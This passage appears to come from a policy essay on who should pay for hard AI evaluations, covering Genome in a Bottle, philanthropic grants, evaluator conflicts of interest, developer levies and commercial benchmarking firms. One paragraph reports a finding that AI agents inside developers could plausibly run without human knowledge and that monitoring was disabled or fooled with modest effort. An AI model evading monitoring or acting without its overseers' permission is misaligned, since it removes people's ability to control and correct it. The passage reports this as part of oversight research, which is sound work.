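Recall = 2,985,000 ÷ 3,000,000 = 99.5%

Precision = 2,985,000 ÷ 2,990,000 ≈ 99.8%

The laboratory has missed 15,000 real variants and reported 5,000 that don't exist. A missed variant could leave a disease undiagnosed, and a false one could lead to needless treatment, so doctors need to know the rate of each error, which a single overall score wouldn't show. NIST says it aims to help laboratories answer the question "So you’ve sequenced a genome, how well did you do?"

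Companies contribute in kind. In August 2015, 10X Genomics, which sold a sequencing technology, released its data on several of the NIST samples (Phillips 2015, *10X Genomics Releases Linked-Read Data*). PacBio, which makes sequencing machines, also contributed. PacBio's *At Genome in a Bottle Workshop, Progress on New Reference Materials* describes NIST's plan to merge new measurements into one public set. It adds that diagnostic companies had already used the first material in FDA applications, and laboratories had used it to satisfy inspectors.

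These gifts also benefit the companies that make them. A company whose machines read difficult regions well gains when the benchmark includes those regions. Its data could also bias the agreed answers towards its own technology. Combining data from several technologies reduces that risk, and rivals can check the public data.

The consortium has since moved beyond one person. *Extensive sequencing of seven human genomes to characterize benchmark reference materials* (Zook, McDaniel and colleagues) describes data for NA12878 and two families, each with two parents and a child. Families provide a check because a variant that appears in the child but in neither parent is usually an error.

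### Why geneticists can publish the answers

Publishing the answers would ruin many AI tests, but it does much less damage to a genome benchmark. A clinical laboratory gains little by memorising NA12878, because its next patient has a different genome. The laboratory could still use the answers to fool an inspector, but only deliberately, whereas an AI developer can contaminate a benchmark by accident when collecting training data from the web.

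Geneticists tune their methods to the published answers. The makers of a program that identifies variants can adjust its settings until its score on NA12878 stops rising. Some programs learn from the answers directly. Google trained DeepVariant, a neural network, on Genome in a Bottle data and held back part of the genome for testing. In 2016 the FDA ran a contest in which entrants analysed both NA12878 and a second genome, whose answers NIST hadn't yet published. A program that fitted only NA12878 would have done worse on the second genome. AI evaluators use hidden test items to detect the same problem.

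The early benchmark was also too easy because the consortium left out a fifth of the genome, including much of the hardest part. A method could score very well and still misread medically important genes in the omitted regions. Geneticists have steadily added harder regions, and a later version for one of the genomes covers about 92% of its main chromosomes.

Most of that progress came from learning more about DNA samples that were already in storage. But the makers of an AI benchmark have to keep writing new tasks, so grantmakers need to keep funding it after the first grant.

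### Grants for hard AI tests

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call partly resembled a genome funder's programme. Anyone could apply, though companies faced a higher bar. Applicants had to document how they tested each model, and Open Philanthropy encouraged them to use Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free software, so that others could run the tests easily.

It wanted tests of AI agents on skills that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as automating AI research, carrying out cyberattacks and undermining human oversight. The tasks would probably have to challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. Ideally, a high score would be strong evidence that a model could do serious harm, unlike a pass on most existing tests.

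Unlike Genome in a Bottle, these benchmarks were meant to have hidden answers. Open Philanthropy suggested that benchmark makers keep a representative set of items private and compare models' scores on the private and public items. For example, if a model scored 60% on the public items and 45% on equally difficult private ones, contamination would be a likely explanation.

Open Philanthropy made an earlier call for proposals in November 2023. Its examples of the work that call funded are LAB-Bench (a test of biology research skills), Cybench (a set of hacking challenges) and families of tasks from METR. The British and American government institutes used all of these in their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024, about a year after the call, which is good evidence for the claim about speed.

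The tests also began to become too easy within that year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat human performance in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. The hardest Cybench tasks take people days, but even they don't directly test whether a model can find the most valuable kinds of unknown software flaw. Open Philanthropy wanted the 2025 grants to pay for more demanding tests. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient" for a large system of outside assessment.

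A donor's interests also determine which tests exist. The 2025 call was a sensible way to get tests of catastrophic risk, but a doctor who wanted a hard test of medical advice in Hausa would have had to look elsewhere. At Genome in a Bottle, a steering committee and other stakeholders agreed which genomes to finish first. A foundation could set up a similar committee of regulators, users and scientists, although it would then move somewhat more slowly.

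### The same donors, investors and staff

Critics doubt that philanthropists are independent of developers. The dispute grew in the autumn of 2026, when several developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs (Transluce, *Governance*), published an open letter on how this should work. According to the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), developers shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should also be confident of keeping their funding after an unflattering report. A grant from an independent foundation would directly meet that last condition.

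In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) asks whether the forum's twelve members are independent. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that these charities create evaluators, and that staff move freely between all of them. Many of the charities are part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and has given heavily to AI safety. The head of one member, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Bak-Coleman compares the arrangement to oil inspectors funded by a charity with ties to BP and Shell. His main concern is whether the public can trust such a structure, whatever the people in it intend.

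Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, reports that Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them.

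METR's reply to concerns about its funding is that it takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. Before METR tightened this rule, Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it would accept gifts from some of these employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. In principle, people with shares in the companies under test could have supplied 49% of METR's income. The current rule prevents this, but it doesn't cover investors who own part of a developer without working there, which is the link that Bak-Coleman and Gyges care about most.

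METR's conflict-of-interest policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, also requires a written account of any potential conflicts among the staff on an assessment. METR must then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the full account would have "materially less trust in the assessment". It aims to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. The outsider test is demanding if METR applies it to its donors as well as its staff, and Bak-Coleman suggests that METR's funding might fail it.

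Free tokens are harder to defend. Gyges points out that tokens are the main product developers sell, so accepting millions of dollars' worth of them isn't so different from accepting cash. Genome in a Bottle also accepts gifts in kind, but it can use another company's data if one withholds its own, whereas METR can't test Claude without Anthropic.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out almost the opposite policy. Apollo generally charges its clients a market rate, because it thinks evaluators should be able to earn a living from their work as other professionals do. It rejects fees that depend on the outcome, and it won't take separate grants or investments from anyone it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in an organization stay out of its evaluation. Apollo's income is easier to understand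 than a large gift of tokens, but Apollo may lose a client after a harsh report.

Neither policy covers friends and spouses in much detail. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people who have worked for developers are well suited to evaluating models. That is probably true, and it explains why evaluators have conflicts of interest, but it doesn't justify leaving any of them undisclosed.

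The forum has a written standard for disclosure, AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in its checklist. Evaluators have to state whether anyone on the team currently works for the developer or a direct competitor, but the question doesn't cover past jobs or job offers. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. METR answered "No" to the employment question in an assessment of Anthropic while one of its evaluators was discussing a job there. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, but a reader who relied on the checklist would have missed them. In a report that covered OpenAI, METR also credited a researcher who had recently left the company, and the checklist didn't mention the earlier job.

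The forum could easily close these gaps by adding a look-back period and asking about job negotiations and donors' investments. It could also borrow a rule from American heart specialists, who let an expert with ties to a competing product discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations. Such a rule could matter for Goodfire, an AI company that agreed to assess OpenAI in November 2026, because Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before.

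None of this shows that donors or friends have changed a finding. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four developers, concluded that their internal AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without human knowledge or permission, at least on a small scale. A METR researcher inside Anthropic also disabled or fooled its monitoring systems with modest effort, though METR thought current models would find this very hard. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published that. But donors who fear an AI catastrophe may welcome alarming results, so the report is weaker evidence against a bias toward alarm.

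Evaluators also show signs of pressure that a change of donor wouldn't remove. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Customers and regulators would have found those comparisons useful. METR needed the companies' cooperation for the project, whoever was paying its staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, so METR now has more to lose from a quarrel.

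Genome in a Bottle is easier to trust, even though companies help write its answers, because any laboratory can buy the DNA and look for mistakes. Outsiders can't repeat a test that uses secret tasks on an unreleased model, so they must rely more on the evaluator's independence. A grantmaker could pay a second evaluator, with different donors, to repeat a sample of the runs. It could also look for funders with no large stake in AI. For Epoch AI, which depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, a second large donor would probably do more for its independence than additional conflict-of-interest rules.

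## Developers should pay together: standards bodies, levies and pooled funds

When a foundation pays for a hard test, it covers a cost of someone else's product. Developers earn money from their models and create the risks, so they are the obvious ones to pay. But a developer that pays its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. Most proposals therefore have developers pay into a common body that none of them controls, which then hires the evaluators.

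### The case for a shared bill

Environmental law has a similar rule, the polluter-pays principle, under which a factory bears the cost of measuring and preventing its pollution. The factory includes that cost in its prices, so its customers pay for it rather than the general public. If AI developers paid for testing in the same way, a bank that runs a model all day would contribute more than a pensioner who has never used a chatbot, whereas both contribute if taxpayers fund the tests.

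A budget tied to developers' spending would also grow as they build larger models, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute has a flat budget until 2030. Developers would benefit too, because a shared test would save some of the work they now duplicate. A hospital would probably also find a good result more convincing from an examiner the developer didn't choose than from the developer's own staff.

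Developers now decide how much outside testing they want. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says developers choose when to bring in outside assessors and how deep the assessments go, based on what they expect to be most useful. It acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes the assessors' results hard to compare.

Some developers have asked for a more formal arrangement. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body that would test the strongest models before release (*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*). Most of the money would come from industry, because the body would have to hire top researchers and pay for a lot of computing. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers and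 is funded largely by their fees. According to the Cato Institute (2026), people from the industry write rules, inspect firms and can expel them, while a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. By September, OpenAI was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

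Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The agreement calls for outside assessments, but *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that it doesn't define who may carry them out or what makes them independent. Two developers could both keep the promise while one hired a much more lenient assessor than the other. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the agreement does have this gap, and one way to close it is to have a shared body pay the assessors.

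### How ISO pays its way

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes about 25,000 standards on subjects from screw threads to information security. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, and each pays dues that depend on the size of its country's economy. ISO also sells its standards, directly and through its members. A copy of ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for managing AI within an organization, costs about 200 Swiss francs.

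The largest contribution to ISO's standards is the time of the volunteer experts who write them, which doesn't appear in ISO's accounts because their employers pay their salaries and travel. If 40 experts on a committee each gave 15 days a year, and each day cost $1,000, their employers would be contributing $600,000 a year to that committee. ISO has estimated that its central office accounts for only about a fifth of the system's administrative costs, excluding the experts' time. Relying on volunteers keeps ISO's own costs low, but it favours companies that can spare people to sit on committees.

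ISO leaves certification to separate companies, which charge organizations a fee to check whether they follow a standard. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers, also for a fee. Schellman, one of these certifiers, certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025. The certificate covers how Anthropic manages its AI work, such as who is responsible for assessing risks, but not what Claude can do.

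A body that makes hard AI tests could collect only some of this income. It could charge dues and testing fees and borrow experts from their employers, but selling the test items, as standards bodies sell their standards, would risk contamination.

### From boiler owners to TÜV

Germany's TÜV inspection associations began as something close to a pooled fund. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim and killed a man. In response, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Tech Policy Press presents this history as a lesson for AI. The members paid for an engineer who worked for the association, so no single boiler owner could dismiss him. In the 1870s Prussia encouraged factory owners to join such associations by exempting members from state boiler inspections.

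The modern TÜVs are large companies that charge their clients. TÜV SÜD alone takes in over €3 billion a year from inspecting lifts, factories, medical devices and much else. German car owners must have most cars inspected every two years, and they choose and pay the inspector, which can be a TÜV or a competitor such as DEKRA. This works fairly well because the law sets the criteria and the state licenses the inspectors, so drivers gain little by shopping around for an easy inspector.

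The arrangement is riskier when an inspection depends more on judgement. In September 2018, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary certified that a mining company's dam near Brumadinho was stable. The dam collapsed four months later and killed 270 people. Brazilian prosecutors charged employees of both companies, but TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. TÜV SÜD has no stock-market investors, because an association and a foundation own it, but it still depended on the mining company for that contract. AI evaluation today relies on judgement more than car inspection does, so the boiler association of the 1860s is a better model for it than the modern TÜV.

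### Rivals who check each other's scores

Competing technology companies already fund a benchmark together through MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium with over 100 members, including Google, Nvidia, Intel and AMD. It runs MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computers train and run AI models. Companies pay dues, and their engineers write the tests in working groups. In a typical training test, the score is the time a machine takes to train a given model to a fixed level of accuracy.

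Each company runs the test on its own machines and submits the result with its code. Competitors review one another's submissions before MLCommons publishes the results, and they have good reason to look for tricks. MLCommons publishes new results about twice a year for training and twice a year for running models, and the working groups use these rounds to replace old tests. The dues therefore support the shared test, while each company pays for its own runs.

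Speed is easier to benchmark than safety, though. It is measured in agreed units, and a chipmaker that wins can advertise the result. A developer gains much less from a test that might show its model helping someone build a weapon. MLCommons has moved some way towards safety testing with AILuminate, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests, but it tests how a model behaves, not the most it can do.

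In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose letting developers pay for shared testing tools through MLCommons. Money from outside the industry would fund the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, and public-interest organizations would run the evaluations. The division makes sense, but a hard benchmark involves both tools and definitions. Its tasks and scoring software are tools, while the score at which a model needs stronger safeguards is part of the definition of safety. Developers could fund the tasks and software without having any say over that score.

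### When the law relies on a document for sale

Selling standards causes trouble when governments build them into law. The EU does this with "harmonised" standards. A toy maker that follows the relevant standard can presume its toys meet the EU's legal safety requirements, so it has a strong reason to buy the document.

Two nonprofits that campaign for free access to the law, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four such standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel from coated objects. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment in March 2024. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public's interest in reading the law outweighed the commercial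 interest in charging for access. It didn't decide whether copyright protects the standards. Later that year, ISO and its counterpart for electrical standards sued the Commission over the release of standards based on theirs.

An AI standards body could face the same conflict. If a government made passing its tests a condition of sale, the public would have a strong claim to read the criteria and method, though not the test items.

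The body would therefore need income that doesn't depend on selling documents. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, for example, writes accounting rules for US companies, and anyone can read them online for free. Companies that issue securities must pay an annual fee towards the board's work, and the SEC reviews that fee every year, as PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps FASB Accounting Fees Steady for 2026* (2026) describes.

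### Three designs for AI

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie set out the simplest scheme in Tech Policy Press in 2025. Each leading developer would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different developer after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie used annual spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company:

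$19 billion × 0.0005 = $9.5 million

$100 billion × 0.0005 = $50 million

They note that this is in the same range as the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Spending has grown since then. Early in 2026 Amazon expected capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent) $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. At the midpoints, the sums are:

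Amazon: $200 billion × 0.0005 = $100 million

Alphabet: $180 billion × 0.0005 = $90 million

Meta: $125 billion × 0.0005 = $62.5 million

Those three companies alone would pay $252.5 million a year. The true figure would be lower because their capital spending also covers things like warehouses and ordinary cloud services. If half of that spending counted as AI development, they would pay about $126 million, more than 11 times this year's funding for CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

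A levy based on capital spending would charge other companies for much of the computing power that Anthropic and OpenAI use, because the two developers rent it. Amazon, for example, could pay a large levy for data centres that Anthropic uses, while Anthropic paid little. Charging each developer for the computing it uses for its frontier models, whether owned or rented, would be fairer but harder to audit.

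A second design would make the government the go-between. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. An opt-in industry fee would fund the system. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, and so less able to do neutral technical work themselves. They want Congress to have the government oversee private auditors instead. But a clearinghouse under direct government oversight might face some of the same pressure.

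A pooled fund already exists. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran it before the Forum took over. The fund makes grants for safety research, including new evaluations. Its initial total was about what one company at the bottom of Koivula and Tlaie's range would pay each year.

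| Design | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | Leading developers, in proportion to AI capital spending; donors may add money | The fund | Left open |
| Federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse, from accredited auditors | Not among its four main recommendations |
| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and several donors, voluntarily | The fund picks research projects and doesn't assign evaluators to models | Normally the researchers |

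The last column matters most for public evaluations. Even an evaluator chosen and paid by a neutral fund may have to sign a confidentiality agreement with the developer before it can see the model. To keep such an agreement from suppressing the results, the fund could pay only for assessments whose method and findings the evaluator may publish, perhaps after a short delay while the developer fixes security flaws. The fund could also own the test items, keep them secret and lend them to each evaluator in turn.

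The first two designs mainly pay for assessing particular models. A fund would also have to set aside part of its income for writing harder tasks, and $126 million a year would leave plenty for that. Even $12 million could pay for a dozen sets of human baselines at $1 million each, the price of METR's proposed extension, if enough specialists were available.

### A fee that companies can't refuse

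The closest precedent for a compulsory levy comes from auditing. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The board inspects the firms that audit public companies and sets standards for their work.

Each year the PCAOB proposes a budget and a fee to fund it. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) explains that the SEC must approve both the budget and the fee, and that the total fee can't exceed the board's recoverable expenses. Ho's *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* puts the 2026 budget at $362.1 million and the fee at $306.0 million. Public companies pay $280.3 million of the fee, and brokers and dealers pay the rest.

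The PCAOB divides the companies' part of the fee in proportion to market value and exempts the smallest companies. A company that made up 1% of the total value would owe about $2.8 million. Enforcement is simple, because an audit firm generally may not give a clean opinion on the accounts of a company whose fee is overdue. Without that opinion, the company would soon be in trouble with its investors and the SEC.

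The fee pays only for supervision, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Under an AI levy on the same model, developers would hire their own evaluators and a public body would check the evaluators' work. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would go further and choose the evaluators itself. The accounting precedent therefore supports making developers pay, but gives weaker support for having a central body assign every evaluator. A middle course would be to spend the levy on hard tests and on repeating some of the evaluations developers have bought.

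A compulsory fee is also less protected from politics than it may seem. The PCAOB collected $375.9 million in 2025, Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reports, and the 2026 fee is nearly a fifth lower. The board planned to cut its staff from 864 to 817 during the year. The money comes from companies, but the White House budget office treats it as subject to the automatic cuts that apply to some federal spending, which tie up $20.6 million in 2026. In 2025 the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, wrote to senators opposing a bill that would have moved the board's work into the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that provision out of order, and the board survived.

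The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, says the fee "functions as a tax", according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. That seems right, and it brings this position closer to the case for having taxpayers pay. A compulsory levy on developers is a tax with a small base and a fixed purpose. Its main advantage over general taxation is that the people who profit from the models pay it.

### Would a joint fund be a cartel?

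The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. His complaint, which has some precedent, is about who gets to write the rules.

In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit (the pipe that protects wiring) faced competition from plastic. A private association was about to vote on allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code, which many states and cities adopted as law. The steel companies paid for 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that this conduct was not immune from antitrust liability.

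Technical cooperation can also lower safety standards. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, in technical meetings, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could similarly agree on an evaluation that none of their models would do badly on.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. That helps, especially if a fixed formula sets each company's payment and the developers never see one another's plans or results before publication. American courts usually weigh the benefits of joint standard-setting against its harms instead of banning it outright. A 2004 law also limits the damages a standards body can owe if it notifies the authorities in advance, but the limit doesn't cover the companies taking part.

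The antitrust risk depends on what the body does. Paying jointly for tests and publishing the results restricts nobody's sales. Hassabis's proposed body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger seemed serious enough, a power that a testing fund doesn't need. An agreement between competitors to produce less, or later, is much harder to defend under antitrust law, so a legislature should probably authorise it explicitly.

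### A handful of members

Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* notes that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI equivalent might start with only a few. With so few members, a large one could have great influence. In the three-company calculation above, Amazon would provide about 40% of the money, so its threat to leave would be hard to ignore. The PCAOB doesn't have this problem because thousands of companies share its fee.

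A fund could weaken such threats by asking for multi-year commitments and keeping a year's income in reserve. It could also separate votes from payments, so that a company paying 40% has no more say than one paying 2%. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. They would also have developers promise both money and model access for several years in one agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw its model while continuing to pay.

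Expertise is harder to separate from influence. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for developers, and a body that borrowed them, as ISO borrows its experts, could end up with tests that suit their employers. To avoid this, the body would need enough permanent staff to write the hardest tasks itself. Hassabis expects a similar arrangement, in which the body first develops tests in consultation with developers and later builds its own and keeps them secret.

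Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Such a body could run a test bank, which is a fairly narrow role, but a government should still decide which developers must take the tests and what happens when a model does alarmingly well.

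### Committees and fast-moving models

An ISO standard typically takes about three years from proposal to publication, because national bodies comment and vote on several drafts. In 2023 the European Commission gave Europe's standards bodies until April 2025 to write standards supporting the AI Act, and they missed the deadline. Many benchmarks would saturate before a process this slow finished.

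A fund can avoid much of the delay if its members vote on procedures and let its staff manage the tests. Members might agree that the staff will replace any benchmark on which the five best models score within two points of each other, and that at least a third of the tasks in a new suite must be too hard for every current model. The staff could then act without another vote. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter at first, and MLPerf's regular rounds show that a consortium can revise benchmarks much faster than ISO revises standards. The fund would still have to start on each new suite of long tasks well before the old one stopped being useful.

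### Companies that stay outside

As the example of five developers showed, each developer does better if the others pay, and a voluntary scheme can't stop any of them from leaving. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised President Trump against the joint body. Another weakness of a clearinghouse with an opt-in fee is that the developers most confident of a good result are the most likely to opt in.

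Developers could promise to pay only if a minimum number of others do. If one member's departure would dissolve the pool, that member loses by leaving. But the rest might not dissolve it, since four developers would still gain by testing together. Large customers could add pressure by buying only from members.

Voluntary membership may be best as a first stage. Congress didn't generally require American brokers to join a self-regulatory body until 1983, almost half a century after it first allowed for such bodies. Hassabis wants a much faster change. Developers would first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the tests before they could sell in the US. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the government was considering a similar plan.

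A rule about market access could also reach foreign developers, and Hassabis would apply his rule to models from any country. The PCAOB's experience shows that such pressure can work. For more than a decade, China refused to let it fully inspect Chinese audit firms. After a 2020 American law put Chinese companies at risk of removal from US stock exchanges, the PCAOB's inspectors gained full access in 2022.

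That threat is weaker against a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. People anywhere can copy the files, and the developer may have no American sales to lose. Making such a company pay the levy would be difficult, but testing its model is easier, because the fund's evaluators could download the weights and publish the results. The paying developers would then be paying for a competitor's test, and they might reasonably object, but the public would learn what the model can do.

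Foreign governments may not accept the results. Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate before treating an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, and they would reserve seats for allied governments from the start. A developer that sells worldwide might otherwise have to pay several national levies, each for a separate set of tests. Governments could avoid some of that duplication by accepting one another's results, as metrology institutes do with calibrations, but only if each could check how the others tested.

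## Customers and insurers should pay: the commercial market for evaluations

Developers would probably pass part of any levy on to their customers through higher prices. Customers can also pay for tests directly, as some already do by subscribing to ratings of AI models. Insurers could also pay, because they lose money when a product they cover does damage. If customers and insurers paid enough, hard evaluations wouldn't need taxes, donations or an agreement between rivals.

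### Why a buyer would pay for an honest test

Suppose a bank spends $20 million a year on AI models. A test that identifies an equally good model for 10% less saves it $2 million a year, so the bank can afford to pay well for the test. It also wants to see bad results as much as good ones, since a flattering result would lead it to buy the wrong model. A developer needs accurate results to improve its model, but it gains from publishing only the good ones.

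Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, grew out of a founder's need to compare models as a buyer. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), the company's founders recall that one of them was building a legal research assistant in 2023 and had to choose a model for each step. Hardly anyone was comparing models independently, and developers' own scores weren't comparable. Google, for example, had used 32 worked examples in each subject to get Gemini 1.0 Ultra's MMLU score above GPT-4's.

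Competition can also push a company that sells evaluations to keep its scores current, because customers won't pay for old ones. Artificial Analysis says in *Access the world's leading insights on AI* that it will try to benchmark leading models within 24 hours of release. METR needs at least one to two weeks, although its tests are much longer and harder to run.

Developers sometimes give Artificial Analysis private access to a model, and that model might be better than the one on sale. To check, the company registers accounts under other names and repeats its tests as an ordinary customer. Its founders told Latent Space that no developer has objected, because each wants to be sure its rivals can't cheat.

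### Who the paying customers are

Artificial Analysis publishes its main rankings for free and doesn't let developers pay for a listing or a result. It earns money from subscriptions, which cost small organizations $417 a month per seat, and from private benchmarks for large companies and AI developers. It had just over 20 staff at the start of 2026.

Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks AI models using millions of votes from visitors to its website. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and began selling a service called AI Evaluations in September 2025. Developers and other companies pay for a detailed analysis of how users judged their models. The company's announcement *LMArena Raises $150 Million* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organizations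 Arena works with.

Arena's annualized revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay based on the number of votes and prompts (Sacra, *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*), so revenue could fall quickly. The voters work for free, so Arena avoids the largest cost of most expert testing. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October.

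Much larger sums go to companies that hire experts to write tasks and grade models' answers. Mercor, one of the largest, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of Mercor's accounts. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or about $409 million in those six months. That would cover 400 sets of human baselines at $1 million each, but most of the contractors' work is for training models.

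| Company | What it sells | Reported revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Analysis of users' votes | $100 million annualized, June 2026 |
| Design Arena | Private evaluations and data on users' preferences | $60 million annualized, July 2026 |
| Handshake | Expert work for AI training | Nearly $1 billion annualized, April 2026 |
| Mercor | Expert training data and evaluations | $614 million, first half of 2026 |

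These figures show that evaluation can be a good business, but much of the money comes from the companies whose models are being tested. Sacra estimates that Design Arena's growth came mainly from contracts with frontier developers. Mercor expects AI start-ups and large companies outside the field to bring it more revenue than foundation-model developers do by 2028. In November it raised $750 million, partly to serve such customers (Foody 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Until that shift happens, the customers who pay for evaluations will mostly be developers buying private tests.

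There is also less competition than advocates of a market assume. Yupp, which ran a similar voting site, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million. A ranking based on votes needs many voters, and voters tend to choose sites that others already use.

### Why expert tasks go into training

A task for an AI agent consists of instructions, a set of software tools, and a way to score the result, whether a developer uses it for testing or training. In training, the model attempts the task many times, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely. A hard task with a reliable score is therefore useful for both, but training on it spoils it as a test.

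Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at developers and their suppliers around the start of 2026 for Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates. Most of those who discussed prices said a task costs $200 to $2,000, or in rare cases $20,000. Two founders said a developer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use. An exclusive task may give a developer's model a skill that rivals lack, an advantage that publishing the task would remove because every developer could then train on it.

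Suppose a company writes 500 tasks that it could sell non-exclusively for $1,000 each, and that exclusive use costs 4.5 times as much.

One non-exclusive sale: 500 × $1,000 = $500,000

One exclusive sale: 500 × $4,500 = $2,250,000

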